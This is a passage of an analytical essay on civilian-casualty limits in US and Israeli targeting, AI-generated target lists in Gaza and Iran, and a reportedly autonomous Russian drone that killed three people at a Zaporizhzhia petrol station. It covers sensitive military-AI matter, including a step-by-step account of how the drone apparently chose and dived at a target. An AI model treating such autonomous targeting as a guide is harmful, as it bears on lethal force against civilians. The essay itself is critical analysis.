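| US, Afghanistan, around 2017 | 0 | No incidental deaths on a command's own authority |
| Israel, before October 2023 | usually 0, sometimes up to 5 | Usual limit for approving a strike |
| Israel, Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | up to 20 | Mid-ranking officers could approve |
| Israel, Gaza, from November 2023 | half the earlier limit | Applied to low-level targets |

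The Israeli limit seems to have worked in the same way, since senior officers could approve more than 20. The US limit in 2003 was higher, at 29, but it applied to the hunt for Saddam Hussein and other leaders. A limit of 20 for a junior fighter can be much more permissive than 29 for a head of state, who is a far more valuable target.

Politics also affected the American figures. The Los Angeles Times article attributes the figure of zero in Afghanistan to the damage civilian deaths did to relations with the Afghan government. The Pentagon accepted more civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, where Military Times (2016) reported a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. The Pentagon had also let the general running the war approve riskier strikes that previously went to a higher headquarters, because asking took time and targets got away. The rules could therefore give civilians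 in Mosul less protection than civilians in Kandahar who faced the same risk.

In 2018 the Pentagon removed these numerical cut-offs from its doctrine, according to Defense Daily. It later counted their removal among the lessons of its campaign against Islamic State. The Pentagon kept its other checks. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) covers a list of places that forces should not strike and a method for estimating collateral damage, which roughly correspond to the prohibitions and the damage search in Arkin's governor.

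Dropping the number avoids the quota problem that Schmitt described. But a commander no longer has a fixed figure at which he must stop and ask, and an investigator can't show that he exceeded one.

### How long a person had to object

One source told +972 that he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Longreads (2024) reproduces the passage, in which he says humans often served as a "rubber stamp". This is one anonymous officer's account of his own habits, though other officers also described spending only seconds. The army says analysts must examine each target independently, which contradicts his account as a description of policy.

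Checking that a target is male catches some errors, such as when a fighter's sister now carries his phone. But it doesn't catch any man the system listed by mistake. Under the US manual, sex and age alone don't make someone a target.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. If 100 officers had divided the list and spent an hour on each name, they would have needed 46 working days. A serious review would therefore have been slow but possible. An army usually has more than a few seconds to decide whether to strike a man asleep at home, unlike the Patriot crew, who thought a missile was heading for them.

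*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that Israel used these AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. Faster software shortens the time a person spends reviewing each target only when an army adds targets without adding reviewers.

### A thousand targets a day in Iran

The US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026 raised the same question on a larger scale. In *'A moral red line'?*, by Rabechault and Zamora for the news agency AFP, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says US forces engaged "as many as 1,000 targets per day". He cited this as an example of the growing use of AI to generate targets, and he considers the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons too narrow to cover this use.

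A thousand a day is about three times the average rate in Gaza in late 2023. But it is one analyst's figure for the peak, and it doesn't include how many targets an AI system proposed or how long anyone spent checking them. Checking each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. Checking each for four hours would take 500 officers. A large military could manage either, so the total alone isn't evidence that reviews were short.

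The timing of the review matters too. Planners could have spent years checking a missile base before the war, and those checks would be just as sound if the base were bombed on a day with 999 other strikes. A mobile launcher that software found that morning is much more likely to get a hurried review. Judging the campaign would require knowing how many targets were of each kind.

Rabechault and Zamora also write that analysts have noted the use of autonomous weapons in US attacks on Iran, but identify no specific weapon or strike. This seems to conflict with the Pentagon official's statement that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements may use different definitions.

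### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In Gaza, a person approved each attack. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian investigators believed no human had chosen the drone's final target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these were the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine had documented.

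Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out how investigators think the attack worked:

1. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station.
2. The drone compared the ground below with stored images to stay on course.
3. Near the station, its software looked for objects it had learned to recognise, probably propane tanks.
4. It picked one and dived.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The drones had cameras and no antennas, and the group of about six that flew that day transmitted no radio signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a fixed route. The software is stronger evidence. Investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer and said its code showed which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

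Reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer they photographed was its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The conclusion about that drone therefore relies partly on its resemblance to other drones and on officials from one side of the war.

The claim that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainians had some earlier support. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and thought it might be a sign of autonomous attack. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS said that, if the findings were confirmed, the deaths would be the first documented case of their kind. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone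 kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and the other accounts all draw on the New York Times, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

The drone also missed its apparent target and exploded against the wall of a neighbouring building. The three people may therefore have died because of both automated target selection and poor steering, which can also make a remotely piloted drone miss.

More importantly, a person had already chosen the petrol station. Unless the station was serving a military purpose, the law of war protected it, and the attack was unlawful whichever tank or pump the drone hit. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would have ruled out a propane tank, but Canning's rule might have allowed it, since an army could claim that the station fuelled its enemy's trucks.

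Autonomy removed one possible safeguard, because an operator watching a video feed might have seen people and turned the weapon away. It is unclear whether the operator in this case would have done so.

### Evidence that machines could do better

Human drone pilots have deliberately attacked civilians in the same war. Human Rights Watch (2025) documented at least 45 deliberate Russian drone attacks on civilians and civilian objects in and around the city of Kherson between June and December 2024. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder. Operators had struck people on foot, people in vehicles, and ambulances that came to help.

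The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* reports a UN count of at least 395 people killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones from February 2022 to April 2025. Not all of these casualties came from deliberate attacks on civilians, but they show that having a human at the controls may do little to protect people.

This is the strongest part of Arkin's case. The pilots in Kherson could see their victims and were in no danger from them, so fear doesn't explain the attacks. A drone with a working ban on attacking civilians would not have carried them out. But the army that ordered or tolerated the attacks would also write the drone's rules, and it would have no reason to include the ban. Rules built into drones could therefore restrain a pilot who disobeys a decent army far better than they could restrain an army that wants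 civilians dead.

Fear and haste mattered more in the Gaza orders. Israel loosened its limits within hours of a massacre, and five senior officers reportedly described the mood in the army with a slang term for all-out war. Anger would not have affected a governor with a fixed casualty limit, but commanders would still have set that limit the same afternoon, unless changing it required consent from someone outside the chain of command.

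Israel's military said that the Gospel, software that recommended targets, helped it find the enemy quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics told OPB that it was unproven at best. Even if such software reduces civilian deaths per strike, total deaths can rise if it also leads to more strikes. A tool that cuts deaths per strike by a third but doubles the number of strikes increases total deaths by a third.

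Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* quotes Bondar's finding that AI-assisted systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Fewer stray drones should mean less danger to bystanders. If each drone had a 2% chance of hurting somebody nearby, using two drones instead of eight would cut the risk from about 15% to about 4%.

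Bondar's figure measures military success, though, and the 2% is invented. An army with eight drones might also use them all against four targets instead of leaving six unused. The danger to civilians would then be about the same, but more of the enemy's equipment would be destroyed. That could be worthwhile for Ukraine, but it isn't evidence that machine rules save civilians.

The al-Najjar case may be better evidence that rules save lives. The same army attacked the same man under two sets of precautions, and his relatives survived the attack under the stricter set, which included phone calls and a warning on the roof. People applied both sets, but a machine could apply the stricter one more consistently than a tired officer, provided someone chose it.

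### Which kind of rule failed

Civilians can die because a rule permits it, because somebody misapplies a rule that should have protected them, or because no rule covers the situation. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, lowering the number of civilian deaths a rule allows would not prevent a strike on the wrong address.

The Gaza order allowing up to 20 civilians at risk is the clearest example of a permissive rule. When officers correctly identified a junior fighter, correctly estimated that 12 people were around him and bombed the house, the system worked as intended. The order probably also permitted the strike that killed Al-Najjar's relatives. If the officer's estimate was much lower than 20, the rule was also misapplied, but only the estimate made before the strike would show that.

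When the army killed a civilian because an old phone number linked him to Hamas, it misapplied its rules, since even the loosened orders were supposed to cover only military targets. It also misapplied them when it killed people whom the phone model had failed to count, if a correct count would have stopped the strike. The misclassified RAF Tornado over Kuwait is a similar case.

Removing the daily cap left a gap in the rules, because each strike could stay within its own limit while the daily total had none. There may have been another gap in the Zaporizhzhia case, if the drone's software did not check for people before diving. The published descriptions of its code cover what it could attack but not what could make it abort an attack.

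Many deaths have more than one cause. Suppose the army mistakes a teacher for a fighter and bombs his home, killing him and eight relatives. The teacher dies because of the misidentification, but his relatives die because of both that mistake and a limit on civilian deaths that lets the army bomb a fighter's family. Correcting the mistake or the limit would have saved the relatives.

The Kherson attacks fit none of the three kinds. The law of war plainly protected the victims, and the pilots broke it on purpose. For Iran, a daily total can't be assigned to any kind without facts about particular strikes. Most individual deaths in Gaza can't be assigned from public information either, and RUSI notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the Israeli military opens its systems. An investigator would need fairly ordinary records: the reason a name was on the list, the number of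 civilian deaths the officer expected, the limit in force that day, and the time between the alert and the approval.
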